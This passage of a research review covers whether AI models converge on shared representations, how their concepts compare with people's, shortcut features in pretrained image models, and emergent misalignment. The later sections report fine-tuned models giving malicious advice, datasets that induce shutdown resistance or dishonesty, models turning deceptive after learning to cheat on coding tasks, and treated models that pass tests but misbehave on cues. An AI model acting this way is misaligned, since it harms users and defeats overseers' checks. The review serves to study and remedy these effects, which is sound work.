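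Suppose there are 13 captioned herbarium sheets (n = 13) and the measure compares each sheet's three nearest neighbors (k = 3). For one fern, the image model's nearest neighbors are sheets 2, 3 and 7, and the language model's are 3, 7 and 9. The models share two of three neighbors, so this fern scores 0.67. Two unrelated models would share k/(n − 1) of their neighbors on average, which is 3/12, or 0.25, here. The measure ignores distances, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out, so two models can agree perfectly on neighbors even if one places ferns and mosses far apart and the other places them almost together.

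Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks were also more alike. They then compared vision and language models on 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions, measuring how many of each item's ten nearest neighbors were the same in both models. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16, which means the two models shared an average of 1.6 of the ten neighbors, compared with 0.1 expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement with some noise or mostly disagreement.

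### The 2026 replications

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some similarity scores rise with the size of the models even when the models have nothing in common. Wider representations produce more accidental similarity, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers from which researchers can pick the best match. To correct for both, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, repeated the whole comparison many times, and took the score τ that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceeded. The calibrated score is

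(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A raw score of 0.40 with a τ of 0.30 becomes 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities among all inputs and depends mostly on the strongest directions of variation. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 before calibration to 0.45 afterward, while the correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbors, but they found little evidence that the overall arrangement or the distances between neighbors converge.

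Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question the surviving result as well. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest neighbors of a fern may include any other plant. Among millions, the image model can find a fern with the same curved frond, while the language model finds a caption about the same species. The overlap between DINOv2's ten nearest neighbors and a language model's fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pictures to 0.008 among 15 million. Pairs of models of the same kind, such as two vision models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, though one pair consisted of two sizes of the same language model, which are likely to be alike anyway. When the number of neighbors was set at 1% of the collection, agreement between images and text stayed stable, so it seems to concern broad groups.

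Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models, including recent ones. On benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models' agreement with DINOv2 leveled off instead of continuing the trend from 2024. On two older language benchmarks, the trend partly continued.

Their conclusion that text and image models share only coarse structure is less secure. They compared how the models ranked distances between ImageNet photographs, using captions of up to 500 words for the text models. Across all the photographs, text and image models agreed 51–58% as much as vision models agreed with each other. Within single classes, the figure was 77–85%, about the same as for the average positions of the classes. By this measure, the models did not do especially badly on differences within a class.

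Comparisons between models of the same kind give different results. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models agree strongly on the overall arrangement of their representations but less on local details. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization* (2026) supports Huh and colleagues, finding that vision models that generalized better agreed more with one another and with human brain responses.

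### Causes of agreement other than the world

Some of the similarity between models exists before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found an average CKA of 0.864 among language models with random weights and 0.612 among trained ones. Training made these models less alike, so a high score may largely reflect their shared architecture.

Shared data is harder to rule out as an explanation for agreement between models. Large models learn from overlapping parts of the internet, and people chose what to photograph and how to describe it. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) argues that shared data alone cannot explain why image and text models agree, but says that separating the effects of shared data from those of shared world structure is an open question.

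Agreement between models also does not show which properties they represent. If every fern specimen were mounted on green paper and every moss on white, a model that sorted by plant and one that sorted by paper could give each specimen the same neighbors. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes this objection in general terms and suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis may need evidence of how models use their representations in tasks.

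### Odd-one-out judgments

Researchers can compare models with people by asking both to pick the odd one out of three objects. *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) did this with 1,854 common objects, using existing judgments from 12,340 people and collecting about 4.7 million from each of two models. GPT-3.5 received the objects' names and definitions, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs. Both models are now several generations old.

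For the people and for each model, 66 dimensions accounted for the choices. Each dimension gives every object a weight of zero or more, and objects with high weights on the same dimensions count as similar. Moss might have high weights on "plant" and "green", a poppy on "plant" and "red", and a green car on "vehicle" and "green". Someone judging by kind would pick the car as the odd one out, while someone judging by color would pick the poppy.

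The models' broad categories matched people's well. Sorting 1,112 objects into 18 categories, such as animals and food, was 83.4% accurate with GPT-3.5's dimensions, 78.3% with Gemini's and 87.1% with people's, where chance was about 10%. People and both models shared 38 of the 66 dimensions. That count is generous because it includes any correlation above 0.2, and a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation. With a threshold of 0.4, 31 of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's matched a human one.

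People had dimensions for red, black and tubular things that the models lacked, while the models had separate dimensions for vegetables and headwear. GPT-3.5's lack of color dimensions is partly due to the test, since definitions of objects often leave out color, but Gemini had no dimensions for red or black either. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models with human ratings of about 4,442 concepts and found a similar gap. Models without sensory input did not recover the features tied to perception and movement.

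How closely a model's categories appear to match people's can depend on how researchers test them. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), a language model's odd-one-out choices explained 80% of the variation in distances that researchers had derived from people's choices, but its ratings of how similar pairs were explained 14%. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4's ratings of sentences typically correlated with people's at 0.60 to 0.90, but agreement was substantially lower when the researchers compared which sentences GPT-4 and people treated as similar.

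### Good and poor examples of a category

People consider a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin. Psychologists call this typicality. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer et al., 2025) tested whether language models represent typicality, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from psychology experiments of the 1970s. The researchers took representations of the items from more than 40 models, with 300 million to 72 billion parameters, and used k-means to sort them into as many groups as there were human categories.

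At each model's best layer, the groups agreed with the human categories at an adjusted mutual information of about 0.55 out of 1. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, which equaled or exceeded the scores of models a hundred times its size.

For typicality, the researchers measured how similar each item's representation was to that of its category name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared these similarities with human typicality ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.2 for most models. The layers that separated categories best did worse on typicality. These results come from one way of reading the representations, so they don't show that a model would fail to name a robin as a typical bird if asked. The study could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because it needed access to their representations.

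Shani and colleagues also claim that language models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. Their score adds the information needed to identify an item's group to the spread of representations within groups. The models' groups come from k-means, which chooses groups to minimize this spread, while the human categories come from people who never saw the models' representations. The comparison therefore strongly favors the models.

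When models answer questions, they favor typical examples more than people do. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 language models for one member of a category and compared 20 of the categories with earlier surveys of people. Oak made up 95% of the models' answers for trees and 31% of people's first answers. For fruits, 14% of people named orange first, but only 3 of 828 model answers were orange. The procedures for models and people differed, and the 20 categories lean toward ones with an obvious best example. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) found a similar lack of variety in word associations. People gave an average of 38.4 different responses to a word, while three language models gave 14.5, 6.8 and 1.4 at the standard setting.

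A model may have learned about oranges and still never give them as its first answer, so these results do not show that the less typical members are missing from its representation. But someone who used a model's answers to list a category's members would miss many of them.

### Rare and unnamed categories

An average can hide complete disagreement about a rare category. If two models share 60% of their neighbors for 9,995 herbarium sheets and none for the five sheets of an undescribed moss, their average overlap is 0.5997. The score for the five moss sheets alone would also be hard to interpret. With ten neighbors per sheet, at most four can be of the same species, so two models could both group the moss perfectly and still score 0.4 on it if they disagreed about the other six.

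Comparisons between models and people usually start from things that already have names, such as the 1,854 objects in the odd-one-out study. They can show that a model lacks a distinction people make, but it is harder to recognize a distinction that only the model makes.

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) looked for such distinctions in 162 vision models. They used 22,248 photographs of the same 1,854 objects and broke each model's pattern of similarities into 50 dimensions. They matched the dimensions between every pair of models and scored how consistently each one recurred, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match in every model. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Differences in architecture, training data, size or performance did not explain which dimensions recurred, which is hard to reconcile with the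 idea that greater size and ability drive convergence.

People then looked at the 64 photographs with the highest weights for each of 1,059 representative dimensions. They could find no common property in 4% of the most widely shared dimensions, compared with 78% of the least shared. Of the most widely shared dimensions, 80% reflected a meaningful category at least in part. The rarely shared dimensions still contributed as much to a model's own similarities as the widely shared ones.

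The categories that models share are mostly ones that people recognize, but much of what each model represents is neither shared nor easy to name. Some of the dimensions that are hard to name may be real distinctions that people have no word for, and others may be mixtures of several distinctions or artifacts of the method that extracted them. Looking at photographs is not enough to tell these apart. A stronger test is whether people can learn the distinction from examples and apply it to new cases.

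### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) found concepts new to people in a chess program. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, not from an unlabeled pool, so the study shows only that a network can contain such concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that probes could also read many human chess concepts from its network. AlphaZero never saw a human game, so human data cannot explain that match, but the rules of chess may make some distinctions useful to any strong player.

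To find new concepts, the researchers compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose in a position with lines it had considered and rejected. They looked for a direction v in the network's activity, with as few nonzero numbers as possible, such that

v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻

at every step t, where z_t⁺ is the activity for the chosen line and z_t⁻ that for a rejected one. For plans that prevent something, they reversed the inequality.

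The next test kept a concept only if examples of it could teach an earlier version of AlphaZero to find the right moves in new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). The test after that removed 27.1% of the rest, keeping only concepts that were easier to reconstruct from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on human games.

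Four grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

The first three grandmasters had 12 puzzles in each test and the fourth had 16. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles in the first test and 24 of 52 in the second, though the second set may have been easier. The study also describes no comparison group that practiced on other AlphaZero games, so the grandmasters may have learned AlphaZero's general style as well as, or instead of, particular concepts.

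The concepts were also partly familiar. In one puzzle, AlphaZero used a bishop to provoke a weakness in the opponent's pawns, a familiar idea, but did so to prepare a queen sacrifice many players would not consider. The grandmaster who studied this concept found none of AlphaZero's four plans before the lesson and two afterward. Schut and colleagues write that such concepts are difficult to label without oversimplifying, so they taught the concepts only through examples.

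## Unintended categories and their effect on later training

Most people who use a pretrained model did not train it. A hospital may build a classifier on somebody else's image network, and a company may fine-tune a language model by training it further on a small set of the company's own examples. Both inherit the categories their models already have. Some of these are accidental, and some are much broader than the examples the company had in mind.

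### X-rays grouped by their lettering

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for similar mistakes in pretrained image networks. In their medical example, to imitate the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when X-rays of infected patients were scarce, they combined two sets of chest X-rays. One was a GitHub collection of 535, including 342 from COVID-19 patients, and the other was 2,597 older X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), none of which showed COVID-19. They then trained a simple classifier on the representations of PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP further trained on radiology images and their captions.

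The classifier's accuracy, averaged over patients with and without COVID-19, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH test image correctly, but on the GitHub images its accuracy was only 75.2%, and it gave a false alarm for 40% of the patients without COVID-19. (The test set had 25 such images, so this means ten patients.)

To find the cause, the researchers broke down the similarity between two X-rays into contributions from pairs of image regions. PubMedCLIP had correctly placed X-rays of COVID-19 patients close together, but much of the similarity between them came from lettering printed on both images rather than from the lungs.

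The classifier's training labels probably contributed to the problem. In the training set, 272 of the 440 GitHub images showed COVID-19 and none of the 2,552 NIH images did, so any sign of an image's source helped predict whether it showed COVID-19. PubMedCLIP also learned from captions, which makes it a poor example of learning without labels.

SimCLR and Barlow Twins are better examples, because they learn only by matching altered views of images. Kauffmann and colleagues found that the similarity these models computed between ImageNet photographs of fish came mainly from people in the pictures. A classifier for 16 kinds of fish built on Barlow Twins scored 83.1% overall but 75.6% on photographs that included people. With SimCLR, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6%, while a network trained with labels lost only two points. The researchers attribute this to random cropping, since a person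 in the middle of a photograph tends to appear in both crops. This looks like feature suppression again, with people as the easier feature.

The researchers found a similar problem in a system that detects factory defects by comparing the pixels in an image of each product with those in images of intact ones. The system relied partly on fine pixel noise. When the researchers switched to a better way of shrinking the images, which removed this noise, the share of defects the system missed rose from 4% to 26%.

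Both kinds of error were fairly easy to fix once the researchers knew the cause. Blurring the images first almost eliminated the defect detector's loss of accuracy. CLIP had relied on logos to recognize garbage trucks, so the researchers removed the parts of an early layer that responded most to text. Accuracy on truck photographs with an added logo then rose from 80.5% to 85.0%.

### Hospitals and cameras

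Pathology networks, which learn mostly from unlabeled images of stained tissue, have the same problem on a larger scale. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten of them and found that their representations grouped images more by hospital than by tissue or type of cancer. Hospitals differ in how they stain tissue, among other things. When a classifier built on one of these networks misidentified a type of cancer, it was often because the image resembled images of other cancers from the same hospital. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a classifier could identify the hospital with 93% to 99% accuracy from all but one of the networks.

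*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) points out that being able to identify the hospital an image came from does not prove that the diagnosis depends on the hospital. The review describes a newer test for this dependence, PathoROB, which covered 20 networks and 34 hospitals and deliberately linked hospitals with diagnoses in the training data. As technical clues became more useful for predicting the label, the classifiers made more errors. Networks trained on more data tended to be more robust, but none was fully robust, and correcting for staining and other hospital differences did not remove the problem.

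Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that such errors come less from the data than from the training method. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, attribute more to the data. They studied the invisible traces that cameras and compression leave in images. In a large collection of captioned web images, for example, football photographs tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of land for sale. The researchers trained networks on versions of ImageNet in which compression settings correlated with the class to varying degrees. The stronger the correlation, the more sensitive the networks became to compression, and also to resizing and camera make.

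These experiments used class labels or captions, so they do not show that the same thing happens without either. The training method also matters, since adding color jitter, blur and grayscale images made a network much less sensitive to all these traces. Whether a network learns any accidental pattern in the data therefore depends on the training objective and on how the images are altered.

### Insecure code and broad misalignment

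An inherited category can also change what a model learns from new examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained security holes. The model also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they named emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) mentions answers that told users to electrocute themselves or called for the eradication of humanity.

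In the most informative control, the insecure code served an educational purpose, and the resulting model did not become misaligned (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026, *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*). Learning to write insecure code is therefore not enough to cause the misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) extended the experiment to eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance. For each area they generated 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They counted a response as misaligned if it showed malicious intent toward people or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers caused broad misalignment in every area, while training on correct answers did not. A model trained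 on bad car advice, when asked for quick ways to make money, suggested robbing a bank.

Models became misaligned even when only some of their training examples were bad. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but for code the share had to reach 75%. Wang and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Turner and colleagues in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and remained 99% coherent.

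### Persona features

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on wrong answers, then steered the original model with each. Ten features controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to pretraining texts that quote morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

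Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of characters, or personas. Fine-tuning on bad answers then strengthens the personas that would give such answers. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues express the idea as

P(y | x) = Σ_p P(y | x, p) · P(p | x)

where x is the prompt, y is the answer and p is a persona. Suppose a model gives a malicious persona a probability of 1% and a helpful one 99%. Asked for ordinary code, the malicious persona writes insecure code with a probability of 0.8 and the helpful one with a probability of 0.02. If we update the probabilities by Bayes' rule, one example of insecure code raises the malicious persona from 1% to 29%, and a second raises it to 94%. If the user asks for insecure code for a class on computer security, both personas might supply it with a probability of 0.8, and the example changes nothing. Fine-tuning does not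 follow Bayes' rule exactly, but the calculation shows why the educational framing could make such a difference.

Other researchers have found similar features in newer models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four open models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned ones almost back to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the features' origin and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides better evidence that the category came from pretraining, because it identified the relevant directions before creating any misaligned model and compared them with random directions.

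### Bird names and other surprising data

Fine-tuning can also bring out a category that isn't malicious. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* that a model fine-tuned on outdated bird names started to behave as if it lived in the 19th century. The old names fit a narrow rule about birds, but they also fit a broader category the model had already learned, that of texts from that period.

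Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched for many more cases. They chose eight behaviors, including a 19th-century persona, resistance to being shut down and signs of distress. They used automated searches to find small datasets, typically of about 150 examples, that caused one of these behaviors without the behavior being obvious from the data. The searches produced 6,575 datasets that raised the chosen behavior above its usual rate in a small model. One contains everyday questions and answers, but the model trained on it apologizes repeatedly when criticized.

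Most of the effects did not depend on the model. 72% of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models tested, and the figure was 85% for the 19th-century persona. In 63% of cases, machine learning researchers who read a sample of the data named a behavior it caused, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The number of datasets does not show how common such effects are in ordinary training, because the researchers searched for datasets that produced them. The increases were often modest, and some disappeared when the researchers retrained the model. But side effects do occur in practice. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a dataset meant to teach business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

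### How far the comparison with category discovery goes

Emergent misalignment resembles the earlier example in which one labeled red cylinder led a model to divide unlabeled objects by color. In both cases, a few examples fit more than one rule, and the model generalizes from them using a distinction it already represents. Examples of insecure code fit both "write insecure code" and "be malicious", just as the cylinder's label could refer to its color or its shape.

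Fine-tuning on insecure code resembles category discovery only to a limited extent. It changes what the model writes, often in only a fraction of its answers, but it involves no pool of novel classes and creates no new group. Discovery methods also usually have several labeled classes to compare, whereas the insecure-code dataset contains only bad code, so the model has no examples of where the bad behavior should stop.

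### Is it really a persona?

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They measured how far 822 prompts lay from the average fine-tuning prompt in the original model's representation. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to that average. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers used the best layer for each combination and averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, so predictions for a single prompt would be less accurate.

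The format of the data also mattered. Presenting the same content as code instead of advice reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. Training on bad medical advice and training on bad financial advice changed models internally in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. This casts doubt on the idea that all these models acquire one general "evil" direction.

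Li and colleagues also told ordinary models to act evil and found no consistent relation with distance. They conclude that fine-tuning does something other than switch on a persona. But the correlations ranged from −0.66 to 0.69 across the four models, and in one model the instruction produced nearly the same pattern as fine-tuning.

A more limited persona account is consistent with much of this evidence. In the formula above, the probability of a persona depends on the prompt, so a malicious persona could be more likely when a question resembles the fine-tuning data. Wang and colleagues had already found ten relevant features, and different datasets activated different combinations of them. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also describe the effect as broad but uneven, and they could partly predict it from the model's activity before fine-tuning.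 Persona features help explain what form the bad behavior takes, and distance from the fine-tuning data may help explain where it appears.

### Where the effect is weak

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. They tested eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and discrimination, and left out questions on the subject of the fine-tuning data. For each behavior they computed

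Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r is the rate before fine-tuning and r′ the rate afterward. A score of 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Averaged over all behaviors and datasets, the score was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B, 0.079 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained models on good answers to the same prompts, and those models barely changed.

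These differences do not follow model size. Qwen3.8-27B may have been unaffected because the researchers trained small add-ons to the network instead of all its weights, and in this design the add-ons left much of the machinery that combines information across words untouched. Ministral's high score may partly reflect a general loss of ability, since it also scored 6.7 points lower on ordinary tests. The researchers fine-tuned each model only once per dataset, so another run could change the ranking.

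The choice of questions also affects the result. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced practically no misaligned answers to the eight questions that most studies use, but the score for discrimination rose by 0.18. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data. When Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real programming tasks, the models became more deceptive but not broadly malicious.

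### Asking for a few more labels

If several rules fit the labels, one remedy is to find out what they are and then ask a person which one is right. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, developed a method for this called DivDis. It trains one network with several classifiers, or heads. Every head must fit the labeled examples, but the method also penalizes heads whose predictions on unlabeled data depend on one another. For heads i and j, the penalty is their mutual information:

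D_KL( p(ŷ_i, ŷ_j) ‖ p(ŷ_i) p(ŷ_j) )

Suppose all the labeled ferns dried green and all the labeled mosses dried brown, while the unlabeled pool has equal numbers of green ferns, brown ferns, green mosses and brown mosses. On this pool, the mutual information between two heads' predictions is 0.69 if both classify by plant, and zero if one classifies by plant and the other by color. Simply rewarding disagreement would not work, because the second head could still classify by plant and give the opposite of every answer from the first, and the mutual information would still be 0.69.

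DivDis then selects for labeling the images on which the heads disagree most, such as a brown fern, and keeps the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues tested this on photographs of water birds and land birds. In the labeled set, every water bird had a water background and every land bird had a land background. On the worst combination of bird and background, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for choosing between two separately trained networks. On the hospital problem, it reached 90.4% accuracy on tumor images from a hospital that was not in the labeled data, compared with 86.7% for the best competing method.

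The results were mixed on the standard versions of two benchmarks, where the unwanted correlation is strong but incomplete. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, in percent. "Group labels" means that the researchers used labels for the misleading property, such as the background, to choose the training settings. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, hair color correlates with gender. JTT and LfF give more weight to examples that an initial model finds hard.

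| Method | Birds, no group labels | CelebA, no group labels | Birds, group labels | CelebA, group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis | 81.0 | 55.0 | 85.6 | 55.0 |
| JTT | 62.5 | 40.6 | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| LfF | 44.1 | 24.4 | 78.0 | 77.2 |

DivDis is most useful when nobody has labeled the misleading property, as is usual when nobody knows about it. Even then, 55% on CelebA is a poor result. The method also needs unlabeled data on which the rules that fit the labels give different answers. If every unlabeled fern is green and every unlabeled moss is brown, a head that uses color and a head that uses plant type will give the same answers.

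For a language model, the extra labels could be examples of good answers. Wang and colleagues started with a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. They then trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, and only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned afterward. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well. But the quick recovery may be partly misleading. *An Emergent Mirage* reports a similar recovery in other models and attributes most of it to differences in answer length. Once the lengths matched, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly.

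### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Another approach is to prevent the model from using the unwanted category while it learns. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, first finds a direction v in the model's activity that represents the concept. During fine-tuning, it replaces the activity h with

h′ = h − (h · v) v

If v is (1, 0) and h is (3, 4), removing the direction v from h leaves (0, 4). The model then has to learn the task without the first number. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that someone must already know which concept to remove, and that the direction may also carry information the task needs.

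Their own method, GRASP, leaves the activity alone and restricts the changes to the model's weights. It fine-tunes the model once in the ordinary way and finds the strongest single direction in the resulting change. It then starts again from the original model and removes this direction from every training step. The method assumes that an accidental pattern runs through all the examples in the same way, while a complex task pulls the weights in many directions. If s is the strength of the accidental pattern, t that of the task, and r the number of directions over which the task is spread, the overlap between the direction found and the true one is at least

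1 − 2t / (s√r)

apart from a term that shrinks as the dataset grows. With s ten times t and r = 4, the overlap is at least 0.9. If s and t are equal, the guarantee falls to zero, and GRASP might remove part of the task instead.

In a 32-billion-parameter model, GRASP eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code and kept 98% of what the model had learned about the task. In a much smaller model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment about fivefold. It also more than halved a rightward political shift caused by fine-tuning on financial advice from Reddit. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues report that GRASP balanced removing side effects with preserving what the model learned about the task better than the other methods they tested.

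Removing the wrong direction can make a model more misaligned. When Li and colleagues took the misalignment direction from a model trained on insecure code and removed it from one trained on bad medical advice, the second model's misalignment rate rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.3%. A remedy may also hide misalignment without eliminating it. Domingues and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which treated models passed the standard tests but became misaligned again when a prompt contained certain cues. Tests of treated models should therefore also include prompts that resemble the fine-tuning data, where Li and colleagues found the most harmful answers.
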